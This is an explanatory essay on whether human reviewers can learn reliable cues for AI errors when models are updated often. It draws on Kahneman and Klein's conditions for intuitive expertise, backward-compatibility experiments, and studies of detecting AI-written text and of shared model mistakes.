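# Frequent model updates and the learning of intuitive cues for AI errors

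## What a cue for AI errors is, and what it takes to learn one

People who work with AI systems spend much of their time judging the output. A programmer reads code that an AI agent wrote, and a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. Both are reviewers, people who decide whether to accept an output, check it further or reject it. Reviewers rarely have time to check everything with the same care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. So reviewers choose what to check closely partly by feel, and look harder where they have seen the system go wrong before. Psychologists largely agree on when such intuition deserves trust, but it is less clear how their account applies to AI systems, whose developers replace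 the underlying models every few months.

### The reviewer who distrusts time zones

Suppose a programmer reviews the work of a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits it and runs commands. After some months, she has come to distrust any change that involves time zones. She remembers a weekly meeting that moved by an hour when the clocks changed, and a report that put late-evening sales on the wrong day. She now works through the dates by hand when a request involves time zones, and skims most other changes.

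Suppose someone checked the agent's last 200 changes and found that 10 of the 50 involving time zones were wrong (20%), compared with 5 of the other 150 (3.3%). A change involving time zones was then six times as likely to be wrong. "Involves time zones" is a cue, which is a feature that a reviewer can notice and that makes an error more or less likely. Cue validity is how well a cue separates wrong outputs from right ones, and comparing the two error rates is a simple way to measure it.

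Both rates matter. If the other changes also failed 20% of the time, the reviewer would be quite right that the agent is bad at time zones, and her cue would be worthless as a guide to where she should look. A useful cue can also fall well short of certainty. Forty of the 50 suspect changes were fine. Even so, by reading a quarter of the changes closely she puts herself in front of two thirds of the errors, 10 out of 15. (She still has to spot them once she is looking.)

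The numbers are invented, but time zones are a plausible weak spot. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on tasks in business software, includes time-zone confusion among its error categories. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) breaks down by cause 200 wrong answers that Llama3-70B, now an old model, gave to questions combining times and places. In 48.2% of them, the model used the wrong offset from universal time for at least one location, and in another 25.3% it mishandled daylight saving. Cue validity can't be calculated from this breakdown, because that also requires knowing how many answers were right and the error rate on questions that don't involve time.

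The time-zone cue is a task cue, which means it lies in the request, and the reviewer can notice it before the agent writes any code. An output cue lies in how the answer looks, such as vague wording or an unusually long explanation. Developers use output cues too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% paid more attention to unnecessarily large or complex changes when they reviewed a submission with a lot of AI-written code. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes a subtler pattern that engineers come to notice after long use of coding tools. The code runs and the tests pass, but when something goes wrong, the program hides the error and keeps running in a degraded state. The visible sign is a broad block of code that catches every possible failure and reports none. According to *AIRA*, human developers do not make this mistake at the same rate or in the same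 form, so ordinary review habits are poorly suited to catching it. If that is right, a reviewer cannot rely only on the cues she learned from colleagues' code.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what they attend to but did not check whether the large changes were in fact the faulty ones, so their study does not show how valid these output cues are. Output cues may also be missing when reviewers most need them, since 51% of the same developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only a task cue can help when a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

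### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

The standard account of when intuition deserves trust comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree about it. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired what experienced people can see at a glance. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment proved flawed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition: something in the situation serves as a cue that brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

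One of their examples resembles the reviewer's situation. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with a developing infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular incidents with the nurses, and some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on cues she had learned on an adult ward would have misread them.

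Kahneman and Klein argue that if intuition is recognition, two conditions must hold before it amounts to skill. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between identifiable features and what happens next. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Decades of picking stocks produce no skill at it, because a stock's price already reflects whatever public information might have predicted it. And someone who never finds out how things turned out can't learn the cues, even in a perfectly regular system.

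**Uncertainty is compatible with validity.** Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, although the best player in the world loses plenty of hands, because good bets are recognisable and pay off more often than bad ones. The outputs of AI systems also vary, even when nothing about the systems has changed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. It treats each task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. A reviewer cannot predict a single run, but she can learn that the agent is more reliable on the first task than on the second. Similarly, an agent that gets one time-zone change in five wrong is unpredictable case by case but still learnable, as long as that error rate stays the same.

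It is harder to judge from the outside whether the requirement for feedback is met. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, compare weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. Forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed. Code reviewers can be in either position. A failing test reveals an error within minutes, but a daylight-saving error that they miss in May may stay hidden until the clocks go back in October, when few people will connect it with the review.

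Larrick and Feiler add that to learn whether a cue predicts anything, a person has to see outcomes both where the cue is present and where it is absent. In their example, a manager learns how the people she hired performed but never learns about the candidates she turned down. The reviewer who checks only the time-zone changes has the same problem. She can estimate the 20% fairly well but can hardly estimate the 3.3%, and she needs both to know whether her cue is worth using.

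*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that feedback matters when the adviser is an AI system. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that the experimenters had instructed to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. These participants only had to learn whether to believe the adviser at all. A reviewer has to learn which outputs to doubt from a system that is mostly right, which is harder, though she also gets far more than five cases.

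Studies of people working with AI seldom create the conditions for learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 such studies and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants saw the correct outcome. None of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Participants' poor performance in these studies is therefore weak evidence that they cannot learn.

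Kahneman and Klein give no general figure for how much practice is enough. They cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, but note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Learning a cue as plain as "this request mentions time zones" is presumably closer to the child's task. Kahneman and Klein hold that where simple and valid cues exist, people will find them, given enough experience and quick feedback that does not mislead.

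### Where skill stops, and why confidence is a poor guide

This kind of skill is specific to particular tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and regard it as normal. Auditors who are expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. By the same logic, a reviewer with a sound feel for the agent's time-zone errors may have none for its mistakes with access permissions, even though both appear in the same window of the same product.

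Kahneman and Klein differ somewhat on whether experts notice where their skill ends. Klein points to engineers and weather forecasters, who tend to refuse questions outside their field, and the paper connects this with clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Kahneman is more pessimistic, and said in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly that experts do not know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise lie. His view seems the safer assumption for reviewers of AI output, at least where feedback is patchy.

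They agree that feeling sure of an intuition is no evidence that it is right, because correct and faulty intuitions feel the same. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he was convinced he could predict how the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in his judgments. On their account, confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together rather than how good it is.

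If an update fixes the agent's handling of time zones and introduces errors somewhere else, the reviewer's distrust of how it handles time zones will feel just as well founded the next morning. So a reviewer's claim that she "knows" a model is weak evidence by itself. Kahneman and Klein advise examining the environment in which someone makes the judgment, and that person's history of learning its regularities.

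### What "environment" means for a reviewer

A fire commander's environment is burning buildings, and the physics of fire stays the same throughout a career. Newborn infants do not change much either. A reviewer's environment includes the tasks people give the system, the wording of their prompts, the model itself, and settings such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

The scaffold, which many people call a harness, is the software between the model and the reviewer that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and context. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also records a narrower usage. There, the scaffold is the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, while the harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its requests and decides when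 to stop. This distinction is useful to people who train models, but the broad sense is enough for a reviewer, who sees only the joint result. Anthropic similarly says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The reviewer therefore learns how a particular combination of model and scaffold fails. Hugging Face notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because of the software around it.

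Any part of the combination can change while the product keeps its name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several such changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle, but a bug repeated the clearing at every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, the same day it released a new model, Opus 4.7. By April 20 it had reversed or repaired all three changes. Users had complained that quality was slipping, but Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A single reviewer with only a few dozen cases and no access to the logs would have had less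 chance of working out what had happened.

Kahneman and Klein's account has obvious implications for environments that a supplier revises several times in two months, although they did not write about such environments. Their definition of validity requires stable relationships. They also cite earlier work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts do better with static material than with material that changes. In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said more bluntly that a very turbulent situation gives no basis for intuition. Specialists in AI oversight have begun to raise the same concern. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list changes in a model's effectiveness over time among the main challenges for human overseers, as cycles from development to deployment grow ever shorter.

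Changes to the model or scaffold do not necessarily make a reviewer's environment turbulent, however. A new model may still make mistakes with time zones, and a new scaffold may not fix them. The question is whether reviewers get enough stable exposure to an AI system to learn valid cues for its errors, and whether cues learned on one version mislead them on the next. One answer is that updates invalidate the cues, so that what a reviewer learned from the old version misleads her on the new one. A second is that the cues carry over, because successive versions keep making much the same errors. A third is that reviewers could not learn the cues even from a system that never changed, because they too seldom find out which outputs were wrong.

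## The view that updates break what reviewers have learned

In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that updating an AI system to a more accurate version sometimes made the system and its user perform worse as a team. On their account, this happens because the user has learned where to expect the system's errors, and the new version can make errors in other places.

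### A doctor and her improved classifier

A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), illustrates the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system's predictions of which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital to decide who gets a place in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Unaware of the new errors, the doctor may trust these predictions and make the wrong decision for some elderly patients.

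Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old system makes 50 errors, all concerning younger patients. She assesses younger patients herself, without mistakes, so none of these errors affects her decisions. The new version makes only 20 errors, but if they all concern elderly patients, she accepts every one. Her wrong decisions then rise from 0 to 20, even though the system makes 30 fewer errors.

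The doctor uses a cue to judge which outputs are safe, whereas the programmer who distrusts time zones uses one to judge which are suspect. In practice, reviewers use both kinds of cue together. A reviewer can work through every time-zone change by hand partly because she skims the rest, and an update does the most harm if it adds errors to what she skims. She is also slow to notice what an update has changed. If it fixes the time-zone errors, her checks keep coming out clean and she may eventually relax, but if it adds errors in access permissions, she does not look closely enough to see them.

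### Compatible and incompatible updates

Bansal and colleagues use "mental model" for the doctor's working beliefs about when she can trust the system, and "error boundary" for the conditions under which it actually errs, such as "all small blue objects". She does well to the extent that the two match, and an update can change the error boundary while her mental model stays the same.

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues carry the idea over to people. Let h₁ be the old version and h₂ the new one. Let m(x) mean that the user trusts the system on case x, and let A(x, u) mean that u is the right action for that case. An update is locally compatible with this user's mental model if

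for every x: [m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever she trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. An update is globally compatible if the same holds without any reference to what she trusts:

for every x: A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

A globally compatible update breaks nothing that used to work, so it is locally compatible with every possible user. The reverse does not hold. An update that added errors only on younger patients would be locally compatible with this doctor, but it could catch out a colleague who trusts the system with the young. A developer with many users can hardly track what each of them believes, which is why Bansal and colleagues turn to the global definition. Since few updates will satisfy it completely, they also define a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version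 also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)),

where A counts as 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over all test cases. A score of 1 means that the update broke nothing. One minus the score is the share of previously right answers that are now wrong. A case that goes from right to wrong in this way is a negative flip. The term "negative flip rate" usually means something slightly different, negative flips as a share of all cases, including those the old version got wrong.

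The score gives every broken case equal weight, whether or not anybody relied on it. In the doctor's example, the score is lowest when all of the new version's errors, 2% of all cases, fall on patients the old version got right. Even then it is 93/95, or about 0.98. An update can therefore score as almost perfectly compatible even if all its errors fall on cases that a particular reviewer has stopped checking.

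Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the usual training objective doesn't depend on what the previous version got right. According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, developers at the time based upgrades only on model performance, often measured by accuracy on benchmark datasets. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, using 200 examples for the first classifier in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second ranked cases by risk better than the first in all six comparisons, yet the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the newer classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases the older one had got right.

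Those classifiers were small, and going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a drastic change from a weak start, so the scores are little evidence of how much a new language model would break. They do show that an update can raise the overall score and still introduce errors on individual cases. Bansal and colleagues propose penalising these new errors during training.

### The box-sorting experiment

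To test the effect on people, the team used CAJA, a web game they built to study human-AI teams. They hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the game, boxes of different shapes, colours and sizes come down an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI adviser named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which stands for doing the task herself and always gives the right answer.

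Accepting a right answer earned $0.04, accepting a wrong one cost $0.16, and computing earned nothing. The experimenters made the penalty heavy to imitate high-stakes work. They assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. Players could learn only which boxes Marvin got wrong, for example every box that was both blue and square. They saw the result after every round.

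Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. At that accuracy, accepting everything earns nothing on average, because the gains (0.80 × $0.04) and the losses (0.20 × $0.16) both come to $0.032 a round. Computing everything earns nothing either. A player's score therefore mostly measures how well she has learned the error boundary.

Each game ran for 150 rounds, and at round 75 the experimenters replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. They divided the players into three groups. For one group, accuracy rose but the error boundary stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the rule for when Marvin failed. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some boxes it used to get right. The experimenters compared these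 groups' results with results from games in which Marvin never changed.

The incompatible update left players with lower scores than no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. The compatible update raised scores. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to players having to learn the boundary again, and the course of the game fits this explanation. Scores rose as players learned the original boundary and then levelled off. The update disrupted the scores, which settled again after a while.

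The payoffs make this result less surprising. A player who knows the old boundary perfectly earns $0.032 a round, and one who knows the new boundary perfectly earns $0.034. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better Marvin is therefore worth only $0.15 to her. One wrong acceptance while relearning would take 80 rounds to earn back, so it leaves her behind a fully informed player whose Marvin never changed. A larger improvement in accuracy, or a longer game, would have left more room for mistakes. The experiment thus shows that relearning can lose a player more money than a better system earns her. How often the losses outweigh the benefits outside the game depends on how much the system improves and how much harm an error does.

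### When an outdated cue is worse than none

An update can harm a reviewer in two ways. She loses a valid cue, and she may keep following an outdated cue, one that was valid only for the earlier version. The harm from each can be calculated from the game's payoffs.

A player who knows the 20% of cases on which the old Marvin fails computes those herself, accepts the rest and earns 0.80 × $0.04 = $0.032 a round. The new version errs on 15% of cases. If all of these lie outside the old 20%, she keeps computing cases on which Marvin is now always right, and earns nothing on them. She accepts the other 80%, made up of the 65% of all cases on which Marvin is right and the 15% on which it is wrong, so her earnings fall to 0.65 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.002 a round.

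A newcomer who knows nothing about the error boundary and accepts every answer earns 0.85 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.010. The experienced player would therefore earn more by ignoring the cue she learned and accepting every answer too. But only $0.008 of her $0.030 loss comes from following the outdated cue. She would have lost the other $0.022 anyway because she no longer has a valid cue.

If the new errors all fall inside the old region, she still earns $0.032, because everything she accepts is still right. She doesn't gain from the update, because she still computes some cases that Marvin now gets right. Most real updates presumably lie between these extremes.

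| Share of all cases that are new-version errors inside the old region | Compatibility score | Earnings per round with the old cue | Earnings per round accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (all of the errors) | 1.00 | $0.032 | $0.010 |
| 4% | 0.86 | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| 3% (errors equally common inside and outside) | 0.85 | $0.008 | $0.010 |
| None | 0.81 | $0.002 | $0.010 |

The experienced player and the newcomer behave differently only in the old region, where she computes and the newcomer accepts. Four right answers earn as much as one wrong answer loses, so accepting pays off on average only if fewer than one answer in five is wrong. The old cue is therefore better than no cue as long as Marvin errs on more than 20% of the cases in the old region. That region makes up a fifth of all cases, so an update can move most of the errors elsewhere and leave the old cue worth following,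 as long as the region still contains a little over 4 of the 15 percentage points of error.

This counts against the strongest form of the view, which holds that a cue from an earlier version is a liability as soon as the system changes. Even a cue that has become pure noise costs this player only $0.002 a round compared with having no cue.

If accepting a wrong answer costs $0.32 instead of $0.16, and the new errors again all lie outside the old region, accepting everything now loses $0.014 a round. Someone who has no idea where Marvin errs should therefore compute everything and break even. The player with the outdated cue still accepts whatever lies outside the old region, and she loses $0.022 a round. Her unnecessary checks cost her much less than accepting the rest. The same is true of the doctor, whose decisions go wrong because she learned from a year of good experience to stop checking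 elderly patients.

### How far the game resembles review

Marvin's errors followed rules that could be stated in half a sentence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game, without updates, to study less tidy rules. They hired 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really playing, which also biases the results towards people who learn.

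Players scored better when Marvin failed on one kind of box, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the boxes had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Even a simple rule took time to learn. One player had a Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

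The results changed more sharply when Marvin's errors were partly random. Players still improved when Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the boxes that fitted the rule and on no others. But when it failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to half throughout. Weak incentives may explain part of this. On boxes outside the rule, accepting Marvin's answer earned only a cent more on average than computing, so a player who distrusted it on every box lost little money.

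Real AI systems mostly resemble this last Marvin. The imaginary coding agent, for example, got 20% of time-zone changes wrong, but also 3.3% of other changes. If reviewers of such a system never learn a reliable cue, an update has little to disrupt. Updates can do the most damage when a system's errors are regular enough for reviewers to have learned them well, as they were in the 2019 update experiment.

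The constant feedback let players build the knowledge that the update then spoiled, but it also limited the damage, because every wrong acceptance immediately cost them money. A code reviewer may not hear about an error for months, so she will probably have learned less from the old version than the players did, and she will also take longer to notice that what she learned no longer holds.

Marvin also differed from a language model in that it gave only one of two labels, so players could judge when it might be wrong only from the colour, shape and size of the box. An update to a language model can change how its answers look as well as which of them are wrong, and the change in appearance could either warn reviewers or mislead them further. The correct labels in the game were deliberately random, to separate knowledge of the AI's errors from knowledge of the job, so players also couldn't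 judge an answer on its merits. A programmer can read the code, and may notice a faulty permission check even where she did not expect one. The game therefore probably overstates the harm to expert reviewers, at least when errors are visible to someone who is not looking for them.

### Whether people notice a real update

The doctor's first difficulty is not knowing that anything has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can tell when a model has changed. Each of 252 participants did eight face-recognition searches, looking through the results for other photographs of a person in an American Civil War portrait. For each search, the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, without telling the participant which.

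On the study's photographs, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and returned 20 results on average, while the older one found 54% and returned 378. Yet participants were only 48.87% accurate at judging whether the model had changed since their previous search, roughly what guessing would achieve. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 62% of the cases where there was none.

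Participants found 63% of the available matches with the newer model and 56% with the older one, a small gain given how much better the newer model was. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. This is weak evidence against Bansal and colleagues, because the participants were new to both models and had no settled cues that an update could make unreliable. The study does support one part of the doctor's story, that users can easily miss a silent update, even a large one.

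Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The users were familiar with the old model, knew that a new one had arrived, and could switch between the two. Each user investigated ten photographs over two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and a combination for 19. One user found that a match the old model had ranked second was missing from the new model's results, which is the kind of loss that the compatibility score counts. The users also disagreed about how the models differed. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. So knowing about the update did not give them a shared or reliable understanding of what had changed.

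People notice some changes in how an AI system presents its answers. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, asked people to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default, with help from an AI system that explained its recommendations. Partway through, an update gave different groups different explanations, while the recommendations stayed the same across groups. Participants could see that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. On the loan task, participants' stated trust in the system changed depending on whether the new explanations agreed better or worse with common beliefs about loans. A reviewer could similarly say that a new version "feels different" and keep accepting the same outputs. It was reasonable for participants to keep following the advice in this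 experiment, because the new explanations were not a sign of new errors.

Other research suggests that the effects of earlier experience last. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust even though an update had reduced performance. Distrust can also last. In the experiments reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions. When the system's stated confidence failed to match its accuracy on only one type of question, people lost trust in it on that type. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites this and another study as showing that an overconfident system leads people to rely on it wrongly in the long run, even if its confidence later matches its accuracy.

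### Drivers whose cars change overnight

Driver assistance is a good place to look for harm from updates, because manufacturers can change the software remotely and drivers have only seconds to react. Mohanty and colleagues describe a case from September 2023. After Tesla released a new beta version of Full Self-Driving, one driver's car swerved towards the median at high speed on a highway, and he had to intervene to avoid a crash. Several other drivers reported similar problems. These reports suggest that an update can create new failures, but they do not show that the drivers were less alert because of what they had learned from the previous version.

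*Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* supports the first of those points. In its tests, the cars did worst in some seemingly simple situations, such as detecting a lane departure, and the report warns that over-the-air upgrades may introduce hidden faults that lead to safety problems. The tests did not study drivers, so they cannot show whether drivers' expectations lag behind the software.

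In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen found that most Tesla drivers check several sources of information when their car receives an update. They are in a better position than the doctor, who never learns that there is anything to look up. Dikmen also found that drivers trust the automation more as they use it, which is sensible while the software stays the same but can be dangerous when it changes.

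Users of language models seem to respond in a similar way when they switch knowingly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. The way they phrased requests had become stable with the old model, but with the new one it began to vary again, about as much as a typical newcomer's. These people chose to switch, and the logs show how they wrote their requests rather than how they checked the answers. Still, unlike the doctor, they did not carry all their old habits over unchanged.

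Relearning is harder if users have stopped giving the system certain tasks. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which discusses how to run experiments on language models with real users, points out that an improvement on tasks people have learned to avoid may not show up until they change their behaviour. A programmer who still lets the agent handle time zones and checks the results will eventually notice that they are now correct. If she now writes all the time-zone code herself, she gets no such evidence and can go on trusting an outdated cue through any number of updates.

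## The view that cues carry over from one version to the next

In the box-sorting game, an update did harm when the experimenters moved some of Marvin's errors to boxes it used to get right. Nobody chooses where a language model makes errors, and there is some reason to expect a new version to make errors similar to the old one's. Language models learn from much the same text by much the same methods, so they may have similar faults. If they do, an experienced reviewer has learned something about language models in general, and she will lose little of her ability to spot errors when the model is updated.

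No single paper argues for the whole of this view, and its support comes from research on other questions. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that some people who work with language models can recognise AI-written text even when it comes from a model they have never used. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and raises concerns about using AI systems to supervise one another. Neither paper claims that a reviewer's feel for errors survives an update.

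### Recognising AI writing across models

Russell and colleagues gathered 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, half written by humans and half by AI. They judged whether a human or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons, but were not told which of their answers were wrong.

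GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four of the readers did not use language models for writing, though one used chatbots daily for other purposes. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they did little better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected better grammar from people than from models. Five other readers, who regularly used language models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical slips.

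Only the five readers went on to the other batches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one batch, and GPT-4o wrote another and then paraphrased it sentence by sentence. The last two came from o1-pro, a version of a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, so none of the five had seen anything like it. For the final batch, the researchers collected the readers' lists of giveaways and told o1-pro to avoid them. The five readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, one written by o1-pro.

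Frequent use did not produce this skill by itself. Russell and colleagues chose their five people to find the upper limit of human performance. One had excelled in a pilot. To find the other four, the researchers tested ten people who often used language models and had edited AI text, and six failed to qualify. Qualifying required 90% accuracy on the GPT-4o batch, so the high scores on that batch partly reflect the selection. The later batches are a fairer test of whether the skill transfers.

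Their ordinary work probably gave these readers plenty of correctly labelled examples of AI writing, which may explain how they learned to recognise it without feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows where the draft came from, and an editor often knows which texts people wrote. The errors in AI writing would not have been labelled in the same way.

### Individual readers

The majority vote hides large differences between the five. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each detected and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles each wrongly flagged.

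| Source of the AI articles | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) |
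| o1-pro with instructions to sound human | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) |

Annotator 3 detected 86.7% of the GPT-4o articles and 100% of the Claude articles, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, and 0% once the researchers had told o1-pro to sound human. This annotator took informality, such as contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human author, but o1-pro often used contractions and colloquialisms. The annotator mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, but in 66.7% of those for o1-pro and 83.3% of those for the final batch. Nobody corrected the answers, so the annotator had no way to find out that the cue had failed. The doctor who trusted predictions about elderly patients made a similar mistake by relying on an outdated cue for what was safe to accept.

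Annotator 2 missed 6 of Claude's 30 articles and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human ones as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues point out that this annotator relied more than the others on AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, so did not know which words it overuses. Three other annotators had never used Claude either, yet each detected at least 96.7% of its articles. So unfamiliarity with a model can hurt someone who relies heavily on one kind of cue, but it does not have to matter for others.

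Some cues carried over to a second company's model and then stopped working on a later model. Only Annotator 1 noticed that AI articles reuse certain first names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Annotator 1 still detected 96.7% of o1-pro's articles, presumably by other cues. A vote among people who notice different cues can stay accurate when one cue stops working. Most reviewers work alone, however, so the individual results are more relevant to them than the vote.

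All three models date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about whether cues last for several years. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 15,000 texts from 15 models released between 2023 and 2026. Texts from the newest models were harder to detect, although judges still commonly associated structured, generic writing with AI. The judges were language models, so the results show that the texts changed but not how well people would have detected the newer ones.

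Recognising AI authorship is also a different skill from recognising errors. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, and a reviewer usually knows that an AI system produced the output. The word "testament" has no cue validity for errors unless it is more common in a model's faulty articles than in its correct ones. The study shows that people can learn regularities in how models write, and that many of these hold across models. Researchers have to compare models' mistakes directly to find out whether the same is true of them.

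### How to measure shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore start from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If the two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and their errors are independent, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

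c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two models that are each 90% accurate would by chance be both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they agree in this way on 92%, their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

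The figure of 0.56 corresponds to two models that are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions and differ in correctness on 8. They therefore share 6 errors, compared with 1 expected by chance. Suppose the two models are successive versions of one product. The new version fails on 6 of the 10 questions the old one got wrong (60%) and on 4 of the other 90 (4.4%). A reviewer who knew exactly where the old version failed would have an excellent guide to the new version's errors, much better than the time-zone cue. In practice, she knows only some features associated with failure, so her cues will be weaker.

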